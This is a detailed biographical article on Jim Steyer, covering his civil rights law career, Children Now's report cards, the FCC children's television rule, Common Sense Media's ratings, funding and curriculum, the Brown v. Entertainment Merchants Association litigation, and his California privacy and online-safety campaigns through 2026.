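# Jim Steyer: civil rights lawyer, Stanford lecturer and founder of Common Sense Media

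## Law, Stanford teaching and Children Now, 1983 to 2002

Jim Steyer (born 1956) is an American lawyer and children's advocate who runs Common Sense Media (Common Sense), the nonprofit he founded in 2003. Common Sense rates media and technology for parents, supplies lessons to schools and lobbies for laws. It does much of its lobbying in California, where an outside group can sponsor a bill by proposing it or helping to draft it, then campaigning for it while a legislator carries it. Common Sense sponsored the state's consumer privacy act of 2018, among others, so Steyer's views on technology tend to become legislation. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids* (2025), he argued that social media had spread everywhere before anyone regulated it, and that this made the work much harder. He now pushes for rules from the outset. Before Common Sense, he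 spent twenty years in legal aid, civil rights law, child advocacy and television production.

### Legal aid and civil rights law

Steyer grew up in New York City. According to EBSCO's *Tom Steyer*, a biography of his younger brother, their mother, Marnie, wrote and produced for NBC's evening news, then taught in Harlem and gave remedial reading lessons at the Brooklyn House of Detention, a jail. Jim Steyer finished high school early and tutored children in reading alongside her at a Harlem public school. He earned his bachelor's degree at Stanford in 1978, did community development work in Asia for two years and returned to Stanford for law school, graduating in 1983.

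At the time the law school offered only one course in which students worked with real clients on campus. Five miles away, East Palo Alto had about 18,000 residents, most of them black, Hispanic or Asian, and two local lawyers. In 1981 Steyer and several second-year classmates began planning a law office there. According to Stanford Law School's *The Making of a Community Law Project*, the students incorporated the East Palo Alto Community Law Project in the spring of 1982, with themselves as directors and no money from the school. That autumn the new dean, John Ely, told them the school would affiliate with the project and help with fundraising if they could raise enough to run an office for two years and the faculty then judged it useful for training lawyers.

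By the autumn of 1983 the students had more than $275,000 in gifts and pledges, and the office opened on 15 March 1984. Its staff lawyers handled landlord-tenant disputes, welfare and Social Security claims and, later, immigration and juvenile cases. Student volunteers ran clinics that helped victims of domestic violence seek restraining orders. The office served over 2,000 clients in its first two years, and in November 1985 the faculty voted unanimously to help raise money for it.

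Disruptor Awards' *James Steyer*, a long official biography, calls Steyer a founder and the original chairperson of the office, and says it lasted nearly twenty years. The law school's history quotes him as one of several founders and credits four years of work by students from several classes. Students from the second wave, who took over after Steyer's class graduated and had to get the office open, wrote that history. They had a reason to share the credit widely, but the dates support their account.

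After law school, Steyer clerked for Justice Allen Broussard of the California Supreme Court. He then joined the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, the civil rights law organisation that Thurgood Marshall founded and that argued *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case that ended lawful school segregation. He helped to lead its Poverty and Justice Program, which developed national legal and legislative strategies on behalf of poor African Americans.

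Some older biographies include a job as a prosecutor. LittleSis' *James Steyer* reproduces one that lists "deputy district attorney" between the clerkship and the Legal Defense Fund, and SourceWatch's *James P. Steyer* quotes another in which he "began his career as a district attorney". A reference entry, *Steyer, James P(earson)*, has "prosecuting attorney" in the same place, with a garbled date. More recent accounts, such as the Disruptor Awards biography and Bett's *Jim Steyer*, omit the job. None of the older three gives a county or a usable year. He probably did work as a junior prosecutor rather than an elected district attorney, and only briefly, since he founded his first advocacy group five years after graduating. But all three older accounts may derive from a single official biography, in which case they are not independent evidence.

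### Teaching at Stanford

Steyer has taught at Stanford since 1986 or 1987, alongside all his other jobs. The reference entry gives 1987 as the start of his lectureship, but Steyer (2009) told a Senate committee in *Written Testimony of James P. Steyer* that he had taught there for 23 years, which would mean he started in 1986. He has taught civil rights, civil liberties, education and children's issues, and his former students include Senator Cory Booker and Chelsea Clinton.

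Steyer's titles at Stanford have varied. Stanford Magazine's *Spoiling Our Kids* (2002) lists him as a lecturer in the School of Education and, the year before, at the Center for Comparative Studies in Race and Ethnicity. About ten years later he was a consulting professor at that centre and in the political science department. He is now usually called an adjunct professor. All of these are untenured posts for people whose main career is elsewhere, so the title "Stanford Professor" in John Wordock Media's *Stanford Professor Jim Steyer Launches Which Side of History Podcast* (2026) is imprecise. The podcast is named after his current course, *Which Side of History?*, which the university lists under sociology. The course covers technology and democracy and relies heavily on guest speakers, including Condoleezza Rice and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman.

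Steyer won the Walter J. Gores Award, Stanford's highest honour for teaching, in 1982–83, his last year as a law student. Stanford University's *Walter J. Gores Awards* lists him as "James Pearson Steyer, Teaching Assistant, Political Science". Some accounts date the award to 2010, but the university names other people for both 2009–10 and 2010–11. Steyer won the award that the university ordinarily reserves for a teaching assistant, although the Disruptor Awards biography describes the prize as going each year to three Stanford professors.

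### Children Now

Steyer started Children Now in 1988 and was its president for eight years. He calls himself the founder, though the reference entry calls him a co-founder. The entry traces his decision to his memories of the children he had tutored in New York. There was also a political reason for such a group. *California's Children*, a Los Angeles Times editorial from the organisation's early days, repeated a saying that children have no clout in Sacramento, the state capital, because they have no vote, and pointed readers to Children Now as a way for adults to supply the votes.

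The group's main tool was an annual report card on California. Its staff collected official statistics on health, safety, schooling and family life, compared them with earlier years and other states, and assigned school-style grades. The 1992 edition, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Crisis Worsening for State's Youth, Yearly Report Finds* (1992), used 27 benchmarks. It gave California a C for education, a C- for health, a D for family life and "unsatisfactory" for both safety and the teenage years, for an overall D-. The grades reflected a 45 per cent rise in juvenile homicide rates over four years and a child poverty rate of 18.2 per cent in 1989. Wendy Lazarus, who ran the group's policy work, offered proposals alongside the figures. She said that closing a loophole in the taxation of business property transfers would raise $2 billion, roughly the amount Governor Pete Wilson wanted to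 cut from education.

Children Now regularly raised the issue of health coverage. Its best-remembered warning is that one in five Californian children had no health insurance and only about half had their immunizations. The uninsured share was one in four in the 1992 report and 18 per cent in the 1998 edition, according to California Healthline's *One In Four Lives In Poverty*.

These grades came from an advocacy group, which designed some of its figures to attract headlines. In 1992 Children Now announced that at least 300,000 children had died or had their well-being put in jeopardy within a year. The total combined 4,829 infant deaths, 63,603 teenage births, 59,612 school dropouts and several other categories, so a girl who had a baby and left school would be counted twice.

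It is also hard to find a law that resulted from Children Now's grades. Steyer said in 1992 that three straight years of Ds had been a warning that "clearly was not heeded". The Los Angeles Times' *Children Called Key Political Issue* (1994) reports that Children Now's executive director, Lois Salisbury, urged Californians to elect leaders who put children first, and that the group asked voters to question candidates about children before the November election. Steyer, still president, pointed to a falling dropout rate as proof that conditions could improve under "constant pressure from the public". Thirty years after his presidency ended, Children Now still publishes the report card, and its *2026 California Children's Report Card* (2026) grades the state on 30 issues.

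### The three-hour television rule

Children Now also lobbied in Washington, where it joined a campaign over children's television. American stations broadcast on public airwaves under licences that they must periodically renew with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The Children's Television Act of 1990 limited advertising during children's programmes and told the FCC to consider, at each renewal, how well the station had served children's educational needs, but it did not set a required number of hours. According to Kidscreen's *FCC agrees to three-hour rule*, the FCC's first regulations, in 1991, defined educational programming so broadly that some broadcasters claimed credit for *The Flintstones* and *The Jetsons*.

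Education Week (1995) reported that the Center for Media Education, a Washington advocacy group, had asked for one hour a day of children's educational programming on every station, supported by the National PTA and many other organisations. The FCC's chairman, Reed Hundt, proposed three hours a week. Clinton (1996), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, announced that the four major networks, the broadcasters' trade association and leading advocates had agreed to Hundt's proposal of three hours, and the FCC adopted it on 8 August 1996.

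The FCC's *Broadcast Services; Children's Television* (1996) sets out an economic case for a common minimum of educational programming. Stations earn their money from advertising, and advertisers pay for large audiences with money to spend. Children are a small audience, and an educational programme reaches only some of them, because a lesson pitched at a four-year-old will bore a ten-year-old. A station that airs such programmes gives up revenue that its competitors keep. A minimum that applies to every station removes much of that disadvantage.

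To count towards the minimum, a "core" programme had to meet several tests:

- Educating or informing children aged 16 and under is a significant purpose of the programme, and the station states its educational aim and target age group in writing.
- It runs for at least 30 minutes, on a regular weekly schedule, between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m.
- The station labels it as educational on air and lists it in a public report.

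The morning limit closed a loophole that had let stations air about a fifth of their educational programmes before 7 a.m. On weekdays, 1.3 million children were watching at 6 a.m., compared with 5.1 million at 7 a.m.

Bedford (1996) explained in *Usual kidvid reform allies are split about "sponsoring" shows on public TV* that three hours would be a "processing guideline" for licence renewals, so it was not strictly compulsory. From 1 September 1997, a station with three hours of core programmes a week got routine approval from FCC staff on this part of its application. A station with less could still qualify by showing a similar commitment through other efforts, such as paying for programmes on another channel. According to Kidscreen's *New children’s programming rules for broadcasters*, any other station went before the full commission, where it could try to prove compliance in other ways.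 Few owners would want to risk a licence that way, so the guideline worked much like a quota. It applied to commercial broadcasters but not to cable channels.

Stations complied with the rule, as the FCC reported in January 2001 in *Staff Reports on Children's Educational Television*. The benefit to children is harder to establish. Jordan (2000), who evaluated the rule for the Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that the big networks put their educational shows on Saturdays and often dropped them from the schedule, and that parents did not know the shows existed. The Cato Institute's *Regulation in Newspeak* opposed the rule altogether, arguing that most stations already aired three hours of educational programmes and that forcing them to carry government-approved speech violated the First Amendment. The FCC conceded that studies disagreed about the average amount, partly because they defined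 "educational" differently, but was satisfied that some stations aired very little. If Cato was right about the average, the rule mainly affected the minority of stations that aired less.

Children Now's share of the credit is modest, since it was one of many groups in a coalition that others led. The 1990 Act owed most to Peggy Charren of Action for Children's Television. The Center for Media Education led the push for the stronger 1996 rule, and its president, Kathryn Montgomery, took part in the negotiations with broadcasters, according to Current, the trade newspaper of public broadcasting. Steyer told the Senate in 2009 that Children Now "helped craft the original Children's Television Act regulations". Taken literally, that refers to the 1991 regulations, which the FCC later admitted had not been fully effective. He may have meant the 1996 rule, since in the same testimony he attributed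 the three-hour requirement to the Act.

### JP Kids and The Other Parent

Steyer left the presidency of Children Now in 1996 and started JP Kids, a company that made children's programmes for television and the internet. According to Stanford Magazine, he was fed up with what was available to his own children. The timing was also good for business, because the FCC had just required every commercial station to air three hours of educational material a week. However, the company's best-known series, *The Famous Jett Jackson*, ran on the Disney Channel, a cable network that the rule didn't cover.

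After six years in the industry, Steyer was angrier with it. *The Other Parent*, which he wrote with Susan Wels in 2002, takes its title from a comparison of how children spend their time. The Ohio Channel summarised it as at least 40 hours a week with media, 30 at school and 17 with parents. Steyer argued that if another adult spent that much time exposing children to sex, violence and advertising, their parents would end the contact. He adopted the critic Neil Postman's standard that adults should reveal the secrets of sex, violence and death in stages, as a child becomes ready, which television does not do.

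Steyer blamed media companies first. New America Foundation's *The Other Parent* sums up his argument that mergers and the pursuit of quarterly profits had turned children's media into a "giant marketing machine", while the FCC stopped enforcing the duties that broadcasters owe in return for free use of the airwaves. His main evidence was the decline in educational programming after deregulation. In 1980, he wrote, each of the three major networks aired more than 11 hours of good educational programming a week. That figure fell by more than half by 1983, after the government dropped its requirements, and network educational programming was under two hours a week by 1990. The FCC cited a similar estimate from broadcasters, an average of two hours a week in 1990. Steyer also blamed parents for passively allowing all this. As a civil liberties lawyer, he denied that he wanted censorship, but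 he argued that a company's right to make coarse programmes did not make it right to do so.

In *Library Journal*, Leroy Hommerding called the book "balanced and stimulating" and said it examined the media "without demonizing" them. An article in Stanford Magazine is a harder test of Steyer's argument because it compares him with the university's researchers. Much of his evidence is about exposure, such as the 8,000 killings he said a child sees on television before middle school, and exposure alone cannot establish harm. The psychologist Albert Bandura had shown in the 1960s that children imitate violence they see on a screen, which supports Steyer. In another experiment, the paediatrician Thomas Robinson taught one group of San Jose schoolchildren to watch less television, without steering them away from any particular programme. Over seven months they gained almost two pounds less than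 a comparison group, and their aggression fell. Robinson could not tell whether they had given up crime shows or *Sesame Street*, so the hours children watch may matter as much as the content that Steyer wanted companies to clean up.

Media companies mostly ignored the book. Steyer expected a bipartisan movement of parents to force them to act, and by late 2002 he was organising a group with the working name Families Interested in Responsible Media. It considered campaigning for protected family viewing hours and an end to advertisements for adult shows during sports broadcasts. Bandura, who had testified about television violence for decades, wished him well but doubted that it would work. "There's no evidence you can mobilize the public for much of anything," he told the magazine. Steyer launched Common Sense Media the following year.

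## Founding Common Sense Media and the violent video game law, 2003 to 2011

Steyer launched Common Sense in May 2003 with $500,000 from donors including the stockbroker Charles Schwab and the investors George Roberts and James Coulter. *The Other Parent* had asked media companies to change, with little effect. The new group would help parents choose among the companies' products, and then organise those parents as a political force. Lisa Guernsey, who writes about children and technology, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that parents then had no easy way to judge whether a video or game would be good for their children. The film and game industries rated their own products, but in a poll that Common Sense commissioned for its launch, only one parent in five "fully trusted" industry ratings. That figure excludes parents who trusted the ratings mostly but not fully, and Common Sense had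 an interest in showing that parents distrusted them.

Steyer pitched the group as part Consumer Reports, which tests products for buyers, and part AARP, the membership organisation that lobbies for older Americans. He met the heads of both. The publishers of the Zagat restaurant guides, which summarise diners' opinions in scores and short reviews, helped the founders design their ratings. The reviews were meant to attract a large audience of parents, whose numbers would give the group influence with legislators.

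Common Sense soon used its audience in this way in a lawsuit over video games. In *Declaration of James P. Steyer in Support of Application*, Steyer (2006) told a federal court that the group helped more than 3 million people choose media and was "uniquely qualified to speak to the interests of parents". But using Common Sense to look up a film review did not amount to endorsing a law.

### How Common Sense rates a title

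Liz Perle, a former publishing executive, co-founded Common Sense and was its first editor-in-chief. Steyer credits her with its tone, which he wanted to be neither judgemental nor preachy. The group's early motto was "sanity, not censorship".

Freelance writers produce the reviews and recommend a minimum age for each title, using criteria drawn from research on child development. They also score particular kinds of content in a grid, including violence, sex, bad language, consumerism, role models and educational value. They give the title up to five stars for quality and suggest questions for families to discuss. Parents and children can post their own reviews. Age and quality are rated separately, so an excellent film can have a high minimum age. The recommended age is an informed judgement about a typical child, and parents can use the grid to adjust it for their own.

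The industry systems are simpler. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which the game industry set up, sorts games into broad bands, including Everyone, Teen, Mature (17 and over) and Adults Only. Hollywood's board rates films in a similar way, from G to NC-17. Neither system rates quality or educational value.

Hollywood's ratings board gave *Bully*, a documentary about bullied schoolchildren, an R for swearing, so anyone under 17 needed an accompanying adult. Common Sense recommended it from the age of 13. The group has sometimes been stricter about games. In November 2007 Steyer asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading marketing, to investigate the ESRB for lowering the rating of a censored version of *Manhunt 2* from Adults Only to Mature. British regulators had kept even that version off the market. Such disputes seem to be exceptions. Technology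 Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, compared the two systems and found largely the same age warnings.

### The school curriculum

Reviews reach only parents who look for them, so Common Sense also began working with schools. In 2006 it started sending schools notebooks on online safety. By 2008 it had expanded these into a free course in "digital citizenship". The schools' own teachers teach the course, which Steyer described as driver's education for the internet. Common Sense expected 500 schools to use it in the first year, and 5,000 did.

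The lessons vary by grade and cover topics such as privacy, bullying and misinformation. One teacher in West Sacramento used a unit on "digital footprints" with tenth-graders who were getting their first smartphones, then returned to it a year later to explain how old posts could lose them a job. In the late 2010s three foundations gave $3.48 million for new lessons, which Common Sense developed with the psychologist Howard Gardner and Project Zero, a research centre at Harvard's education school. By 2025 the course reached 1.4 million educators in more than 91,000 schools, about 70 per cent of the country's schools. Those totals do not measure how much of the course each pupil receives.

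In 2024 researchers at the London School of Economics tested its effect on 215 pupils aged 6 to 16. They measured media literacy, attitudes to misinformation and related skills before and after teachers taught the lessons over as little as six weeks. In three of four age groups, at least half of the pupils improved meaningfully, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

A before-and-after test can show that pupils did better at the end, but not how much of the gain came from the lessons. Pupils may also improve because they grow older, learn the same things elsewhere or see similar questions twice. They mature little in six weeks, but such a short gap makes practice at the test a more serious worry. A comparison group, like the one in Thomas Robinson's television experiment in San Jose, would help to separate these causes. The sample was also small, averaging about 54 pupils per age group,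 and a short study cannot show whether the gains last or change what children do online. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for a course in most American schools.

### Who pays for Common Sense

In its early years Common Sense was funded mainly by gifts from individuals and foundations, as Steyer told the court in 2006. By 2025 it was a $34 million organisation with about 140 staff, and philanthropy supplied about half of its revenue. Its large donors include the Carnegie Corporation, which has given $7.4 million since 2014, and Craigslist founder Craig Newmark, who has given $10.5 million. Another $10 million or so a year, just under a third of revenue, came from 21 "distribution partners". Most partnerships combine money with a joint programme. Cable and streaming companies, for example, license the reviews to display beside their films and shows. Common Sense also sells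 memberships to parents, and in 2020 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that has made small investments in about ten educational technology companies.

Steyer's brother Tom, who made his fortune running a hedge fund, introduced him to business leaders and sits on the group's board of advisers. CalMatters, a news site that covers California politics, reported in May 2026 that Tom Steyer and his wife, Kat, had given the group at least $5 million over the years. Tom was then running for governor and, if elected, might have to decide on bills that his brother's organisation had sponsored. He told CalMatters that he trusted Jim's expertise but would not "slavishly follow" him.

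The more persistent objection is that Common Sense takes money from companies whose products it rates and which it lobbies to restrain by law. Since 2014 it has also let film studios advertise its endorsement, which gives them a reason to care how its reviews turn out. Jamie Court, president of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, has worked with both Jim and his brother Tom. He told CalMatters that Jim is "a little bit more accommodating to the companies" than Tom, since his job requires him to deal with them.

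Steyer answers that he tells partners in advance to expect criticism. "You don't like it? Don't work with us," he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy. A spokeswoman said the group keeps its editorial and advocacy work independent of its media partners. The figures partly support him. The 21 partners pay $10 million in total, an average of less than $500,000 each, and Common Sense could survive losing an average partner. But one or two may pay much more than that. Common Sense would not disclose what it receives from OpenAI, one of the 21, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI is a larger payer.

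The Los Angeles Times raised a different conflict in September 2010, asking in a headline whether Common Sense was an advocate or a lobbyist. The newspaper described the group as one of the most zealous supporters of state limits on selling violent games, and accused it of "splitting hairs" over the difference between advocacy and lobbying. American charities may lobby within limits, so the label matters less than the fact that Common Sense campaigned for a law against selling some games to children while parents relied on it to review those games impartially.

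### California's violent video game law

The law in question was Assembly Bill 1179, which Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed on 7 October 2005. It prohibited shops from selling or renting a "violent video game" to anyone under 18, and required a two-inch "18" on the front of the box. To qualify, a game had to let the player kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault an image of a human being, in a way that met three further conditions:

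- A reasonable person would find that the game as a whole appeals to a "deviant or morbid interest" of minors.
- It is patently offensive by the community's standards of what suits minors.
- The violence leaves the game as a whole without serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for minors.

A second definition covered games that let players inflict torture or similar cruelty, but California later conceded that it was unconstitutional. The maximum fine was $1,000, according to *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 U.S. Supreme Court decision that ended the case. Children could still play the games, and their parents, grandparents, aunts, uncles and guardians could still supply them.

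Leland Yee, a San Francisco Democrat, carried the bill. Common Sense Media (2006) called itself the "lead sponsor" on one page of its request to take part in the lawsuit and "a co-sponsor" on another. It helped draft the text with constitutional scholars, wrote background memos on the health research and on parents' attitudes, and explained the bill to the governor and to legislators of both parties. It also compiled a video of violent scenes from games such as *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* and *Postal 2*. The games journalist Leigh Alexander pointed out that every game in the video already had a Mature rating. The video showed what children might buy if shops ignored the ratings, but it was not evidence that the ratings were wrong.

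In *Precedent Be Damned*, a hostile law review article, Calvert and Richards (2006) treated the bill as political theatre. They noted that courts had already rejected similar laws in Indianapolis, St Louis County and Washington state, and that Schwarzenegger, whose approval rating was 36 per cent, signed this one surrounded by Girl Scouts. The bill was unlikely to survive a court challenge from the start, and their criticism also applies to Common Sense, whose legal advisers would have known of those rulings.

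Two trade groups, the Video Software Dealers Association and the Entertainment Software Association, sued within two weeks. They argued that the law punished speech for its content, that its vague terms would frighten shops and designers into censoring themselves, and that the "18" label forced companies to carry a government message. They also disputed the science behind the law. Judge Ronald Whyte blocked the law in December 2005, before it took effect.

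Common Sense then tried to strengthen the scientific case by attaching statements from six experts to its brief. It had permission to file as an *amicus curiae*, an outsider who offers the court information. The Video Software Dealers Association and Entertainment Software Association's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Their Motion to Strike* (2006) objected that only a party to the case may introduce expert testimony, and that California had chosen to offer none. Common Sense Media (2006) replied that it had the contacts and resources to find these experts, while the state had relied only on the studies that legislators had seen.

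Whyte (2007), in *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment*, excluded all six statements because the industry had not had the usual chance to question the experts. He had some sympathy for the law's aim. He wrote that most parents hope their children will grow up to have healthy sexual relationships but also to be non-violent, so shielding them from senseless violence might matter more than shielding them from obscenity. But he permanently barred enforcement, mainly because the state had not shown that violent games did more harm than violent television, films or websites, according to JURIST's *Federal judge issues permanent injunction against California violent video game law* (2007).

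### The campaign before the Supreme Court

A federal appeals court upheld Whyte's ruling in 2009, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear California's appeal in April 2010. Steyer lobbied state attorneys general, as both sides sought their support. The Los Angeles Times' *Common Sense Media fires opening salvo in battle over California law* (2010) printed part of his letter to Mark Shurtleff of Utah, who had once tried to stop the release of a game about killing police officers. Steyer found it "perplexing" that an official who promised to protect children might side with the game industry. Shurtleff sided with the industry anyway, as did eight other states and Puerto Rico, while eleven states backed California.

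Theodore Shaw of Columbia Law School wrote Common Sense's brief with Kevin Saunders of Michigan State. According to Columbia Law School's *Professor Theodore Shaw Writes Brief for Supreme Court Case* (2010), they argued that children have no constitutional right to obtain violent games, and that saying so would strengthen parents' control. They also drew on the court's rulings on young offenders. Earlier that year the justices had barred life sentences without parole for juveniles who had not killed anyone, partly because adolescent brains are still developing. Shaw argued that if young people are that open to influence, a state may take care over what influences them.

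In September, Common Sense Media published a poll, *72 Percent of Adults Support a Ban on the Sale* (2010), which reported that nearly three-quarters of adults would support a law against selling "ultraviolent or sexually violent" games to minors without parental consent. The result explains why legislators liked the bill, but the First Amendment exists partly to protect speech that majorities dislike.

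### Why the court struck down the law

The court ruled against California by seven votes to two on 27 June 2011. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for five of the seven. He reasoned that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, so the First Amendment protects them as it protects books and films. A government may not restrict speech because of its content, with a few long-standing exceptions such as obscenity and incitement.

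California had tried to fit its law, Assembly Bill 1179, into one of these exceptions by borrowing the wording of obscenity law. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the court had let a state ban selling minors sexual material that would be obscene from a child's point of view. Scalia answered that obscenity covers only sexual conduct, that a legislature cannot create a new exception by deciding that some speech does more harm than good, and that the United States has no tradition of keeping violent stories from children. He cited Grimm's fairy tales, in which Hansel and Gretel bake their captor in an oven.

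The law therefore had to pass "strict scrutiny". Under this test a state must identify an actual problem, show a compelling interest in solving it, and restrict no more speech than the solution requires. Ambiguous evidence counts against the state.

California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. It relied mainly on research by the psychologist Craig Anderson. Scalia found that most of his studies were correlational, so they could not establish whether games made children aggressive or aggressive children chose violent games. Some studies were experiments, but they found only slight effects. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Anderson had also testified that the effects were about as large as those of television violence, and that researchers had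 found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons.

That testimony also damaged the law because, if cartoons do similar harm, a state that restricts only games is not seriously addressing it. Scalia called the law "wildly underinclusive". The law also let any aunt or uncle give a child a supposedly dangerous game. As a way of helping parents, it was too broad, since it applied to children whose parents did not object to the games. Parents also already had the ESRB ratings. In 2004, FTC investigators had found that 69 per cent of unaccompanied children aged 13 to 16 could buy Mature games; by 2009 about 20 per cent of those under 17 could. Scalia did not think the remaining gap justified restricting speech.

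Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, voted against the law only because its definition was too vague. He thought the majority was too quick to assume that immersive games affect children the same way books do. He also noted that the industry had adopted its ratings under threat of federal regulation, and that the ruling might now remove that threat.

The two dissenters would have upheld the law for different reasons. Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the founding generation would not have recognised any right to speak to children without going through their parents. Justice Stephen Breyer considered the restriction modest and the evidence sufficient. He cited studies that followed children over time, and statements by medical associations that playing violent games may do more harm than watching violence. He also thought it absurd that a state could stop a 13-year-old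 from buying a picture of a nude woman but not a game in which the player tortures and kills one.

Breyer admitted that he could not say which researchers were right, and wanted to defer to the legislature for that reason. Scalia thought the same doubt was enough to strike down the law. They disagreed largely about which side should lose when the science is unsettled. Common Sense's six excluded experts probably would not have changed the result. They might have added evidence of harm, but the law still would not have covered violent films and cartoons.

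The opinion also set limits on laws that require parental consent. Scalia wrote that a state could perhaps enforce a prohibition set by a parent, for instance by making a concert promoter turn away children whose parents had forbidden them to attend. But a state could not require consent for all speech to children, because the same power would let it keep them out of a political rally or a church without a parent's consent.

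California had asked for a more lenient test, which lets a legislature act on a reasonable prediction of harm. Scalia replied that the court had applied that test to a content-neutral rule. A state must therefore prove much more to restrict what children see than to regulate a company's conduct regardless of what it publishes.

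## Privacy and social media campaigns, 2012 to 2026

Since the Supreme Court struck down California's video game law in 2011, Steyer has mostly backed laws on how companies treat their users. The early ones dealt with the data companies collect from children. Since 2022 they have dealt mainly with product design, and technology companies have argued in response that the design of a feed is also speech.

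### *Talking Back to Facebook*

Steyer published *Talking Back to Facebook* in May 2012, the month Facebook went public. Chelsea Clinton, his former teaching assistant at Stanford, wrote the foreword. He groups the dangers of digital media under the initials RAP, for relationships, attention and addiction, and privacy. Children who conduct their friendships online may get less practice being with people in person. Constant messages make it hard to concentrate or to stop looking. Children also post things about themselves before they are old enough to foresee who will read them.

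He pressed the privacy point when Terry Gross interviewed him that month on NPR's *Fresh Air*. "Youthful indiscretion is exactly the same as it's always been," he said, but its consequences can be much greater when children are constantly taking photographs on their phones. This is his best argument, because it holds even if social media does not change how children behave, as long as a record of their behaviour lasts and spreads.

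The book does not give enough evidence for his claims about relationships and attention. It mixes advice with anecdotes, which cannot show whether Facebook makes children lonely and distracted or whether children who are already lonely and distracted spend more time on it. Long-term studies could not have answered this by 2012 either, because Facebook had opened to the general public only in 2006.

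Steyer advised parents to get more involved in what their children did online rather than keep them offline. He suggested filtering what young children see and making judgements that fit the child's age and the family's values. Because parents cannot change how Facebook stores or sells data, he also wanted new laws. One proposal was an "eraser button" that would let young people delete what they had posted. Representatives Edward Markey and Joe Barton had included one in their Do Not Track Kids Act of 2011, which Congress never passed.

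### Why Steyer turned from Congress to California

The main federal law on the subject is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which requires websites to get a parent's permission before they collect personal data from children under 13. Steyer has called the period when it passed "the stone age of digital media", before Google had an audience and Facebook, YouTube and Twitter existed. COPPA gives a 13-year-old no more protection than an adult. It also applies only to services that are directed at children or that know a user is under 13. A general service can therefore ban younger children in its terms and ask for a birth date, which a child can easily fake.

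Common Sense joined a coalition behind the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would set rules for social media, online games, messaging apps and video services that minors use. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in the previous Congress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, but the House did not. Its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025.

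The House and Senate disagree mainly about a "duty of care", a legal obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps against particular harms to children. On 29 June 2026 the House voted 267 to 117 to pass the KIDS Act, a package that includes an update to COPPA and a version of KOSA without a duty of care (Axios, *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety*, 2026). KOSA's Senate sponsors, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, called it "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, 2026). On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved their version, which still needs a vote of the full Senate and then agreement with the House (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026).

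"Congress has been missing in action for 30 years," Steyer told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2025. He was exaggerating slightly, since Congress had passed COPPA in 1998, but it had passed nothing comparable for teenagers. California offered him a better chance because Democrats who were open to regulation controlled the legislature and the largest technology companies had their headquarters there. The state also has nearly 40 million residents, a large enough market that companies sometimes apply its rules nationwide.

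### Erasing posts and protecting data

In 2013, California passed an eraser button law that Steyer supported, and it took effect in 2015. Websites and apps must let registered users under 18 remove their own posts, and must tell them how. The law does not cover copies made by other people or anything others post about the child. A company can also comply by hiding a post from the public while keeping it on its servers. An embarrassing photograph does the most damage when classmates copy it, so the law does little about the problem Steyer had described on *Fresh Air*.

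The student data law, Senate Bill 1177 of 2014, was stronger. It bars companies that run websites and apps for schools from selling pupils' information, using it to target advertisements or building profiles of pupils for anything but education. Requiring consent instead would be a poor safeguard, since a child can't refuse software that a teacher assigns. Steyer called the law "a big win for kids". It took effect in 2016, and more than twenty other states have since adopted similar laws. Common Sense later acquired a commercial interest in the field when its for-profit subsidiary launched a platform for evaluating companies' privacy policies.

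The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 covered adults as well as children. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had gathered enough signatures to put a privacy initiative on the statewide ballot. Legislators passed their own bill in June 2018, and he withdrew his initiative. Common Sense helped draft the legislators' bill and campaigned for it. Steyer argued in the San Francisco Chronicle that families deserved "the right to informed consent" over their personal information.

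The act lets Californians find out what a company has collected about them, have it deleted and tell the company not to sell it. A company may sell an adult's data until the adult objects, but it must get permission before selling the data of anyone under 16. A parent gives that permission if the child is under 13, and the teenager gives it otherwise. Most people never change a default setting, so requiring permission probably protects more children than a right to object would.

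The act took effect in 2020 and remains in force. That year Common Sense endorsed Proposition 24, a ballot initiative that strengthened the act and created a state agency to enforce it. But the special rule for under-16s applies only when a company knows a user's age or deliberately ignores it. Later laws have tried to close that gap by requiring companies to find out which users are children, which has raised new objections.

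### Campaigns against the platforms, 2018 to 2021

In 2018 Steyer started a campaign called Truth About Tech with Tristan Harris, a former Google employee, and Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook. They argued that companies make phones and apps habit-forming because longer use brings in more advertising revenue. Common Sense put $7 million into the campaign, and partners including Comcast and DirecTV donated media and airtime worth another $50 million. Those partners had their own reason to help, since they competed with Google and Facebook for viewers and advertising.

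Steyer then edited *Which Side of History?*, a collection of essays on technology and democracy whose contributors include Michael Bloomberg and Sacha Baron Cohen. Accounts differ on whether it came out in 2020 or 2021, but 2020 is more likely because news outlets were already discussing one of its chapters in December 2020. In that chapter, Steyer and Bruce Reed, a Democratic policy adviser who later joined Common Sense, argued for changing Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that broadly shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Steyer has reused the book's title for his Stanford course and his podcast.

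In April 2021 Steyer launched the Future of Tech Commission with Deval Patrick, a Democrat and former governor of Massachusetts, and Margaret Spellings, education secretary under George W. Bush. The commission assembled proposals on privacy, competition, content moderation and unequal access to technology.

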